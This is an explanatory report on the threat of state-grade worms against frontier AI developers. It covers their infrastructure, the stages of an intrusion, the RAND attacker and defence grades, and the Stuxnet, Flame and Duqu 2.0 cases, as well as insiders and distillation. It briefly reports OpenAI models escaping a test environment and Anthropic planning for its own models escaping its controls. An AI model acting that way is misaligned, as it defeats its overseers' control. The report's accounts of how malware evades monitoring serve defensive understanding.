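# State-grade worms against AI developers: the threat, the record and the response

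## An AI developer's systems and what a worm does inside them

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. The Morris worm, which a Cornell graduate student released in November 1988, carried no destructive code, but its copying alone disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. A state-grade worm is so sophisticated and expensive that normally only a well-resourced government agency could build it, regardless of who uses it. Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran, is the standard example.

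The possible target is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Such companies guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training, more closely than any other asset. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pointed out in May 2025 that a thief could do this on outside machines, where none of the developer's monitoring or safeguards would apply.

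As of early December 2026, no public report describes a state worm breaching a frontier AI developer. The closest is Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, which relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies' defences fall short against skilled government hackers, but does not report a break-in. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a government that steals secrets has good reason to keep quiet, unlike ransomware criminals, who must contact their victims to get paid. Most of the evidence on this threat is therefore by analogy, from state malware in other industries and from cruder worms that did reach AI companies. The evidence on how the companies build their systems is direct, but it is limited to what they choose to publish.

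### From a laptop to a running model

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is one of the fuller public accounts of an AI developer's systems. OpenAI has since rebuilt parts of them, but the main components are common to the industry. They are easiest to understand in the order that research passes through them.

A researcher starts work on a new training method on the same laptop they use for email, web browsing and chat. The laptop also holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to other systems. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, that researchers' laptops sometimes still stored model weights, but expected this to become less common.

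The researcher's code goes into a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of the company's software. OpenAI also manages its infrastructure through code, though not necessarily in the same repository. Engineers write files that specify how the machines should be configured, and an automated system enforces that configuration, usually several times a day. An attacker who can edit the right file can therefore change how the machines are set up.

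Automated build and release systems, which engineers call CI/CD pipelines, take code from the repository, test it, package it and install it. They need powerful credentials to do this. OpenAI restricts who may create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines because those pipelines can access secrets. It also requires more than one person to approve a change before it is added to the code that the pipelines deploy.

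The packaged code then runs on a training cluster, a large group of machines with specialised AI chips and a fast network between them. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns jobs to machines, to share out the work. Training produces the weights, which go into dedicated storage. RAND (2024), a US research institute that studied the theft of model weights, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected substantial growth. Finally, an inference cluster loads a copy of the weights and answers users' requests. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

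All of these parts depend on the identity system, which identifies each person or program making a request and determines what they may do. OpenAI built its identity system on a Microsoft product and added a service called AccessManager, which routes requests for sensitive resources to the right approvers. Access to the storage that holds weights requires several approvals and expires after a set period.

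### Why the developer cannot simply cut the connections

Weights are useful mainly when they are online. This limits the obvious defence, which is to keep them on machines with no connection to anything else (an air gap). OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* names two connections the business needs. Users' requests must reach the machines that host the weights, and researchers need weights on research machines to train new models. RAND likewise counts the need for constant online availability among the main limits on isolation, at least for a commercial company.

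Other connections follow from how the work gets done. The build system has to reach both the repository and the clusters to ship anything. Every part has to reach the identity system, and security staff want logs from everywhere in one place. So a route of several hops from an ordinary laptop to the weights exists by design, for legitimate work, and a worm would not have to create its own.

RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require reading the full weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that returns the model's answers and resists copying of the file. An interface gives less protection to other secrets, such as the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training begins. The architecture is small enough for someone to memorize and take out, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights.

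Tighter separation also slows research, as its strongest advocates tend to admit. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the strictest grade of protection for weights, said that the compartments typical of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company. Moving engineers to the data centres would also be extremely hard, because they do not want to live in the desert. Thiergart left open whether a company could keep serving users at all under the strictest protection.

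OpenAI's response to an incident in the summer of 2026 shows how containment can disrupt research. After its own models escaped a test environment, the company paused frontier model runs in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run them fairly quickly, then went through the workloads (the individual jobs on the clusters) one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in mid-August a significant number of workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environments, and that the effort had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

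rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of that document, reports that the company expects defence to get harder partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies in maturity. A frontier developer's perimeter, the controls that separate its internal systems from the outside world, therefore lies partly in other companies' facilities.

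Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to restrict model weights to air-gapped networks. An air gap would be a serious obstacle to an intruder but would not guarantee protection, since Stuxnet reached isolated machines on infected USB drives.

### Worms, viruses, human operators and poisoned updates

Strictly speaking, a virus inserts its code into another program and runs when that program runs, so it usually has to wait for somebody to open something, though people use the word loosely for all malware. A worm is a complete program that doesn't need another program to carry it. It spreads by exploiting flaws in software or by using credentials it finds along the way. Installing security patches promptly stops most worms that depend on flaws, but not those that exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of. Whatever a worm does besides spreading,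 such as stealing or deleting files, is its payload.

Many serious intrusions involve no worm. A person, or a team working in shifts, breaks into one machine, looks around, and picks the next. The operator brings judgement, and can stop when something looks like a trap. But the operator also needs command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs malware already inside a network, and can attend to only so many machines at once. Suppose that taking over a machine needs ten minutes. One operator working alone has ten machines after an hour and forty minutes. A worm whose every copy makes one further copy in those ten minutes has 1,024. (A worm built for stealth would spread far more slowly than it could.)

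This distinction affects how defenders should respond. If the security team cuts the outside connection, a human operator can no longer see the network and the intrusion stalls, but a worm that carries its own instructions keeps spreading through whatever internal connections remain. Plenty of real malware spreads by itself and also contacts its operators for new instructions when it can.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that publicly available frameworks for offensive AI agents now automate each step of an intrusion, and that their users range from state services to lone individuals. Replacing the human at the keyboard with such an agent does not turn the malware into a worm, but it removes much of the delay that used to make a hand-steered intrusion slower than a self-running one.

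In a poisoned software update, the attacker alters a product at its supplier, and customers install the altered version through the normal process, often automatically. One success can reach thousands of organisations, but the altered software does not copy itself, so it reaches only the product's customers. The two methods are easy to combine. A poisoned update can deliver a worm, and a worm that steals a programmer's publishing credentials can poison the packages that programmer maintains, so that each package carries the worm to new victims.

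### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions by worms and by people tend to pass through similar stages. Anthropic sorts the attacks it plans for into six routes: four for getting in, one for gaining wider access once inside, and one for taking data out. Two more stages are implicit in this scheme and useful to list separately: credential theft, and command and control.

Anthropic lists four ways to gain entry, the first foothold: an employee's laptop or phone, a supplier's software, the company's cloud servers and services, and physical attack, which covers stolen devices, implants in an office and pressure on staff to help. Most of these footholds don't give direct access to the model weights. For example, an infected laptop in the finance department is a problem, but the model isn't stored on it.

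The intruder starts to close that distance by stealing credentials. A stolen credential often works better than a software flaw because the login that follows looks like ordinary work. AI developers have put considerable effort into making stolen credentials less useful. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described hardware security keys for signing in, hourly reauthentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credential is valid. Anthropic says the location rule is meant to make stolen tokens useless on the attacker's own machines. It would do less against a worm, which may already be running on a company machine in an approved location, but it does force the intruder to work inside the network, where the company has a chance of noticing.

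After stealing credentials, the intruder moves to other machines in the same organisation, which security staff call lateral movement. The standard obstacle is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and tightly controls traffic between them, so that a compromised laptop cannot reach a training cluster directly. The intruder is more likely to go through shared systems, moving from the laptop to the repository, then to the build system and then to the clusters. At some point the intruder usually needs greater permissions than the stolen account has and must find a way to get them.

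Command and control, the operators' remote direction of the worm, may run alongside all of this or be absent, depending on egress, the flow of data out of a network. OpenAI's research clusters block outbound traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, which makes it hard for malware there to contact its operators. Malware can do so more easily from staff laptops, because people need the web to do their jobs.

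The last stage is the effect, which can be theft, tampering or destruction. Theft requires exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the network, and the large size of the weights makes this harder. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold weights. It hopes the caps will eventually make copying the weights so slow that someone would notice before the copy was complete, but in 2025 it still called them preliminary.

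Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. A noisy worm may have a dwell time of minutes. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 controls along the path from entry to extraction. These give the defender many chances to shorten the dwell time, but the company aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

### Why "inside" no longer means "trusted"

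A firewall is a device or program at the edge of a network that controls which traffic may cross. Companies once relied on it heavily, and machines behind it accepted one another's requests with few checks. Anthropic's list of ways in shows the limits of that approach. A firewall helps protect a server that faces the internet, but it does little about a library that an engineer installs on purpose, a laptop that picks up malware at home and is then brought to the office, or an employee who acts under coercion. Once a worm is behind the firewall, the lack of checks between machines makes it easier for the worm to spread.

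The alternative, called zero trust, is to check the origin and permissions of every request, including those from inside. OpenAI lists zero-trust architecture among the protections for its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the change involves. From April 2026 the company made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and delayed most new product features.

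Anthropic was also responding to a risk from its own autonomous AI agents. It explained that its use of them had outgrown the older methods of access control and monitoring, and that it now had to plan for its models escaping its controls as well as for outside attacks. An agent with an employee's permissions is a new kind of insider, and if it is hijacked or makes a mistake, it can do much of what a worm does. OpenAI similarly designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

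Mutual checking concentrates trust in the systems that do the checking. A worm that controlled the identity system could obtain valid credentials for nearly everything else. If it controlled the build system, it could send its code to the clusters as an approved release, and identity checks between services would not detect it. Changes to these systems therefore need more scrutiny than other changes. Anthropic requires cryptographically signed code and, for some changes, additional reviews in the repositories that contain its security infrastructure.

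## What makes a worm state-grade

Investigators usually have to infer who built a worm, and how much work it took, from the copies they capture and the machines those copies infected. Six features help them judge whether the work was beyond an ordinary criminal group.

### Six features to check

The first feature is the use of several zero-days. Each use risks exposing the flaw and getting it patched, so several in the same worm suggest an organisation with a stock of them. A single zero-day is weak evidence, since the worm's author may have found it by luck or bought it.

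The second feature is a fraudulent digital signature that computers trust. Software makers sign their programs with a private key, and a certificate from a recognised authority lets a computer check the signature. An attacker who steals the key or forges a certificate can pass malware off as a real company's product.

The third is knowledge of a particular target. If the payload acts only on a specific arrangement of equipment or software, whoever wrote it must have known that arrangement in detail and probably had a replica to test on. The fourth is the ability to cross into isolated networks, where the worm has to work without instructions from outside. The fifth is staying hidden for months.

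The last is development cost. Malware contains no invoice, so analysts have to estimate this from everything else, and their estimates can differ enormously.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft sorts attacks into five grades, called operational capacities, by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions to study the theft of research ideas.

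| Grade and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (or an insider with fewer resources but significant access) |
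| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources |

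The most capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. RAND describes the grades as thresholds on a continuum and treats their titles as examples, so an operation's grade depends on its resources. A government's low-priority operation can rank as OC2. A state-grade worm is one that normally takes an OC4 or OC5 operation to build.

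RAND also asked experts how likely each grade was to succeed with particular methods against an average technology company with basic defences. Their answers show which of the six features separate states from criminals. They gave an OC3 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, and an OC4 operation over 80 percent. The gap was wider for direct access to zero-days at scale, at 20 to 40 percent for OC3 and 60 to 80 percent for OC4. The experts gave only OC5 a better than even chance of reaching an air-gapped network, at 60 to 80 percent, and gave OC3 and OC4 20 to 40 percent each.

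These scores are rounded summaries of opinion. The experts disagreed more about the two highest grades than the lower ones, and access to zero-days at scale was among the most disputed items. The scores also date from 2024, before AI agents could automate each step of an intrusion.

Known cases are also an imperfect basis for a definition, because they are the ones that somebody caught, and the best-hidden malware may look different. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

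### Stuxnet

Stuxnet has nearly all six features. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (version 1.4, February 2011) counts four Windows flaws that had no patch when the worm exploited them. Two helped it spread and two gave it greater permissions on a machine. But others already knew about two of these flaws. A security magazine had published details of one in April 2009, well over a year before Microsoft patched it, and criminals had exploited another before Stuxnet did, in a November 2008 variant of the common trojan Zlob.

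Stuxnet's drivers, which run with deep access to the operating system, carried valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010. The next day, the security company ESET identified a new Stuxnet driver with a signature from a second firm, JMicron.

Stuxnet targeted a particular set of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. It looked for Windows computers with the Siemens software used to program these controllers, checked that the controllers matched its target, and then changed their code. It also hid the changes, so an engineer who inspected a controller would see nothing wrong. Symantec reasoned that the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a test site with the same equipment, though it labelled its account of the attack as speculation.

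The computers that engineers use to program such controllers often have no network connection. Stuxnet could spread over a local network and then get onto these computers by removable drive. Its operators could not expect to reach it there, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. Copies on the same local network could also update one another.

Self-copying helped Stuxnet reach isolated machines, but it also spread the worm far beyond its target, where outsiders could find it. The earliest sample dates from June 2009, a year before a Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm. By then it had reportedly destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 machines, even though its developers had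 limited its copying. For example, it deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three machines from it.

Estimates of Stuxnet's cost are too far apart to be much use. Symantec suggested that five to ten core developers may have needed six months, not counting testers and managers. That is two and a half to five years of one person's work, which on its own would fit within RAND's OC3. SecurityWeek relayed a Dutch newspaper's report that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, at or above the ceiling for OC5. Two experienced malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted that figure. Some of the gap may come from counting different things, since the operation also needed a replica plant and someone to get the worm inside the target, as well as people to write the code.

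The June 2009 sample also had no signed drivers and did not use the flaw that later let the worm run automatically from a USB drive. An investigator who caught only that version would have found a less impressive weapon made for the same purpose.

### Flame

Flame was built for espionage. It took screenshots, logged keystrokes, copied documents and switched on microphones to record conversations, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its operators had used it for at least two years before researchers exposed it in May 2012. It could copy itself across a network, but only when the operators turned that function on.

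Flame's most remarkable feature was a forged Microsoft signature. A certificate authority signs a short fingerprint computed from a certificate, so if an attacker can produce two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers had known for years that MD5, an old method of computing fingerprints, allowed such collisions, but one Microsoft licensing service still used it. Flame's developers exploited this with a previously unpublished variant of the collision attack.

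A computer infected with Flame could pose as a source of Windows updates for other computers on its network. Those computers checked the signature on the fake update, found it valid and installed Flame. In June 2012, Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates involved. Anthropic and other companies that require signed code depend on attackers being unable to forge valid signatures.

Flame collected information widely and had no single machine to sabotage, so a worm can be state-grade without close knowledge of one target.

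### Duqu 2.0 inside Kaspersky

The closest precedent for a state worm inside an AI developer is Duqu 2.0, which infected the Russian security company Kaspersky in 2014. Kaspersky's work was detecting such malware, but the intruders still stayed in its network for months.

According to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), the attack on the company began with an employee in one of its smaller Asia-Pacific offices, probably through a targeted e-mail. The employee's machine was fully patched, so Kaspersky suspected a zero-day. The attackers then appear to have used a second zero-day, which Microsoft patched in November 2014, to gain domain administrator rights, which give control over the Windows computers on a network. They regularly pushed a small backdoor from a central server to the other machines, "almost like a worm infection", and sent a much larger espionage platform to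 machines that interested them. Kaspersky identified more than 100 variants of the platform's plug-ins.

Much of Duqu 2.0's spread was automatic, but people directed the operation and chose where to look more closely. An intrusion at an AI developer could easily work the same way.

Duqu 2.0 ran almost entirely in memory. An installer package decrypted the code and ran it there, and another zero-day gave it the highest permissions in Windows. Restarting a machine cleared the malware, but the attackers had also infected servers that seldom restart, and used them to reinfect the others. The malware was hard to find and study because security products look for unusual files on disk. Investigators can copy a disk and examine it later, but to find Duqu 2.0 they had to capture a machine's memory while it was running.

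The attackers had also studied Kaspersky's own product. On machines running its antivirus software, the malware altered one of the antivirus drivers in memory so that the driver treated the malware's processes as part of the antivirus program. The product then stopped monitoring those processes, and its self-defence feature, which normally prevents malware from shutting the antivirus down, protected them instead.

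Kaspersky could not establish exactly why the group had chosen it. The intruders seemed most interested in its research on groups like theirs and in its future technologies, including a secure operating system and products for detecting advanced intrusions. Kaspersky calls such victims "utilitarian" targets, companies that attackers compromise to improve their own capabilities. The group had compromised another, a Hungarian certificate authority, in 2011. Other victims of Duqu 2.0 were more typical espionage targets. Virus Bulletin (2015) listed hotels that had hosted negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme, and Symantec's *Duqu 2.0* added two telecoms operators and an electronics manufacturer.

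Kaspersky found the intrusion in early 2015, when a prototype for detecting advanced intrusions showed signs of a complex attack during a test on the company's own network, according to its report *Duqu is back* (2015). The intruders had apparently been looking for information on this kind of product. They realised they had been found once Kaspersky began disconnecting critical systems. Virus Bulletin reported that they quickly wiped the mailbox and browsing history of the machine where the attack had started, so nobody can be certain how they got in.

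Kaspersky explains in its technical paper what it takes to remove Duqu 2.0, but does not recount its own clean-up. Restarting every computer at once, as after a massive power failure, would clear the malware from memory. The attackers had prepared for this by installing drivers on a few machines with direct internet connections. The drivers could let them back in, disguising their traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic. They could then log in with stolen passwords and install everything again. A complete removal therefore meant restarting the machines together, finding those drivers and replacing the stolen passwords. Even then, one of the flaws the attackers had used remained open to anyone who knew of it until Microsoft patched it on 9 June 2015, the date on Kaspersky's paper.

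Duqu 2.0 used up to three zero-days, and its developers knew their target in detail. Researchers reported that one of its drivers carried a valid signature from the electronics maker Foxconn. As far as anyone knows, the only technical feature of a state-grade worm it lacks is the ability to cross an air gap.

### Cases that do not fit

Some malware looks like a government's work even though it uses no known zero-days. The Hacker News (2026) described fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005 that the security company SentinelOne analysed in April 2026. It tampered with software for high-precision calculations and spread by itself, so that computers across a whole facility would produce the same wrong answers. Checking a result on a second machine might therefore not have revealed the error.

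Fast16 spread through weak passwords on shared folders, according to SC Media's *Fast16 malware*, so a checklist that required zero-days would have missed it. The article identifies the malware's driver, which altered programs according to a set of rules, as the sign of a state sponsor. Its developers put their skill into the payload and used a crude way of spreading, presumably because it was good enough. Nobody publicly documented the malware for some 21 years.

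The ransomware worm WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US and British governments attribute it to North Korea. It spread with EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the month before.

The worm itself was poorly made. Microsoft had patched the flaw in March, so EternalBlue worked only on machines whose owners had not installed the update. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day, which stopped most of the outbreak. The extortion did not work well either, because the criminals could not reliably tell which victims had paid. WannaCry also displayed a ransom demand on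 the screen of every machine it infected, so it was hardly concealed.

Criminals have meanwhile moved closer to what states could do. Mini Shai-Hulud, a credential-stealing worm, reached AI companies in 2026, and worms that carry a language model could supply some of the judgement that once required a team of operators. In 2024, RAND's experts already gave OC3 operations a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with an attack through code that the victim builds into its own software. A poisoned software package is therefore weak evidence that a state is responsible, although breaking into several leading technology companies in one campaign used to look like the work of an intelligence agency.

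### Author, quality or effect

"State-grade" could describe who made a worm, how good it is, or how much harm it does. The most useful choice for a defender is quality. On this reading, a worm is state-grade if it stays hidden for months, or is plainly designed to, and also has at least one of four scarce capabilities:

- several zero-days;
- stolen or forged signing certificates;
- a payload that required detailed knowledge of one particular system;
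- a way into isolated networks.

The definition leaves out cost because outsiders cannot measure it. Stuxnet, Flame, Duqu 2.0 and fast16 all qualify, but WannaCry does not, even though it was attributed to North Korea and caused widespread damage.

Defining state-grade worms by their author would include WannaCry but exclude a copy of Stuxnet that criminals had stolen and reused, which seems backwards for defenders. It would also depend on attribution, which often rests on secret intelligence and sometimes remains inconclusive.

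A worm's effect is also a poor guide to whether it is state-grade, because the effect depends so much on the victim. WannaCry paralysed some organisations but could not spread to patched machines at others. NotPetya, also released in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage by exploiting flaws that Microsoft had already patched. A worm that copied model weights and then deleted itself might have no visible effect, yet be among the worst outcomes for an AI developer.

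There is a serious case against defining "state-grade" by a worm's quality instead of its author. A government can do things that no worm can, and its next move may not involve software. RAND's experts put the chance of placing an agent on a company's staff below 20 percent for OC3, 40 to 60 percent for OC4 and above 80 percent for OC5. RAND also points out that states build tools to use many times, so another attack costs them far less than the first. A company that dismissed a crude worm from an intelligence service as "not state-grade" could miss the start of a longer campaign. Authorship matters less for stopping the copy that is spreading now than for what the company does over the following months, such as whom it warns and how closely it vets its staff.

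The standard for quality also changes over time. Several zero-days in one worm was extraordinary in 2010, but AI tools that find software flaws could make it ordinary. The label would then either cover many criminal worms or need a higher threshold. A higher threshold seems better because "state-grade" is relative to what other attackers can do at the time, although a worm could then lose the label without becoming any less dangerous.

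### Why the first hour cannot reveal the author

A security team usually starts with one alert and a fragment of malware from one machine. At Kaspersky, that fragment could have been the small backdoor, which on some machines contained no outside server address and only waited for a signal from within the network. The attackers also changed the encryption and file names from one attack to the next, so a search for matches with earlier victims might have found nothing.

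Working out what a worm does and who made it takes longer than responders have in an emergency. The first public report of Stuxnet came on 17 June 2010, and for almost another month Symantec's products identified it only as a generic Trojan horse. Symantec explained how the worm altered industrial controllers on 6 August, 50 days after the first report. News reports naming the United States and Israel as its makers came nearly two years after the first report, and neither government has openly confirmed them. The formal American accusation over WannaCry came seven months after the outbreak.

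Attackers can also plant false clues. One Duqu 2.0 driver contained the nickname of a Chinese hacker, and another contained a phrase that hinted at Romania. Kaspersky thought these fairly easy to see through, but it had time to study the code and could compare it with samples of the 2011 Duqu. It concluded that the two versions shared source code that had never been public, so the same people, or close partners, must have written both. Symantec agreed that the new version had evolved from the old one, but neither finding identified a government.

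In 2011, Kaspersky noticed that the group behind Duqu seldom worked on Fridays and never on Saturdays, and that its files had timestamps from a time zone two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. By 2014 the attackers were faking nearly all of their timestamps. One victim of Duqu 2.0 also appeared to have been infected by a different elite group, so genuine clues from one network may come from two intruders. WannaCry showed that an exploit's developer and its user may be on opposite sides.

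Even without knowing who wrote the malware, a team in its first hour can observe which machines the malware has reached, which credentials it could have taken there, and whether it keeps spreading after the outside connection is cut.

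## Whether a state would attack an AI developer with a worm

The case for expecting a state to attack an AI developer with a worm rests on three premises: states want what frontier developers hold, present defences would not stop a capable state, and a worm is a sensible means of attack. If only the third is false, developers still face state intrusions, but through human operators, recruited employees or some other means. They would have less reason to pay for defences that matter only against malware that spreads without instructions.

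### What a state would gain

Governments have long stolen commercial technology. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike called China-affiliated hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. China has historically denied such allegations.

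There is less evidence about AI companies in particular. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging. A security executive quoted there thought the reports were probably true and said that state-backed groups were "aggressively targeting AI vendors", but no evidence links that intrusion to a state. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described a later wave of attacks on the software that AI companies build on, and Google's threat analysts attributed one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea. In the same wave, hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. They auctioned the data, which suggests that they wanted money more than AI.

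The further behind a state is in AI, the more it would gain from stealing a model. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released a freely available model that matched the latest American ones at finding security bugs but lagged at other tasks, according to researchers cited in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, another freely available model, is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited users because of its skill at cyberattacks. A government that can download a similar model has little reason to risk stealing one. Stolen weights also lose value quickly because developers often replace their best models.

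This argument does not apply to anything the companies have not released. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that an adversary who obtained such discoveries could in theory read large amounts of Western data. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Such a discovery might fit in a short document, so an egress limit designed to slow the copying of terabytes of weights would not protect it.

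A state could also want to watch a rival's progress or slow it down. A state need not be behind to want either, and one that had nearly caught up might care about them more.

### Cheaper routes: insiders and distillation

Even a state that badly wants a model may not need malware to get it. It could recruit someone who already has access or place an agent on the staff. RAND's experts thought the strongest states would probably succeed at this.

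Anthropic has had a minor case of insiders exceeding their assigned work. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, a restricted model that is among the company's most capable. Anthropic closed the route the same day it learned of it. Nobody took any weights, and there is no sign that a state was involved.

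Using a model is much easier than copying its weights. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, so a single recruit would have to deceive a colleague or obtain that colleague's credentials. An insider can also change sides, or be caught and lead investigators back to the government that recruited them. These problems make malware more attractive, perhaps combined with an insider who can carry it past the perimeter.

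Distillation lets a company imitate a rival's model without a break-in. The company sends the model a large number of tasks, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. US agencies warned about the practice in September 2026.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) accused seven China-based labs of distilling its models. CyberScoop lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu among them. The most detailed figures are for Moonshot. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so individual accounts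 may not have looked unusual. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over a longer period. These are accusations by a competitor, although the White House had also claimed that Moonshot distilled one of Anthropic's models, Fable.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement at high-risk tasks such as coding and cyberattacks. Transcripts and exchanges are different units, but 23 million exchanges probably easily exceed the transcript threshold.

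Anthropic tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text Claude writes between tool calls. When Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the altered transcripts, the benefit to a copier fell clearly for coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

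Distillation's limits matter more to a government than to a company trying to build a cheaper chatbot. The seven labs all targeted models on general release, and none targeted Mythos. A model's answers reveal little about how the developer trained it or what its researchers have found since, and collecting them does not disrupt the developer's work.

Blocking distillation could also make break-ins more likely. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make other ways of extracting a model's abilities more expensive. A state that now has its companies distil Claude could decide that it needs the weights.

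The first premise is therefore fairly strong, but mainly for unreleased models, research findings and sabotage. For a model that anyone can pay to use, distillation will often be good enough.

### How well the companies are protected

RAND grades defences on a scale that mirrors its five grades of attacker, the operational capacities OC1 to OC5. Each security level describes how well a company protects its model weights:

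- SL1 is likely to stop amateurs (OC1).
- SL2 is likely to stop most opportunistic attacks by a capable professional (OC2).
- SL3 is likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders with comparable capacity (OC3).
- SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies (OC4).
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5).

The wording is weaker for SL5 because nobody can be confident of stopping those operations. The levels also cover only the weights, so a company could protect them well and still lose its research ideas, or lose weeks of work to a worm that wiped its laptops.

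On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify this, according to The Jerusalem Post. One critic, Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta reports. The gap between SL3 and SL5 is very large, because an OC5 operation can have a thousand times the budget of an OC3 one.

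Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade. Outside reviewers may not know about a company's secret controls, or may miss weaknesses visible only from inside, so the true grade could be higher or lower. But a grade slightly above or below SL3 wouldn't affect the second premise, which requires only that a capable state could get through. Anthropic had already conceded this in August.

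Anthropic describes the limits of its security in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models between February and July. It designed its protections for model weights to resist cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that chain together new zero-days are out of scope, and Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer can currently stop them. Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of the reviews.

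The exclusion of insiders may be broader than it sounds. Anthropic's safety policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Critics argue that this could include hundreds of people, some of them at companies whose data centres Anthropic uses. Anthropic reads the definition more narrowly, and the two sides disagree partly about what counts as access.

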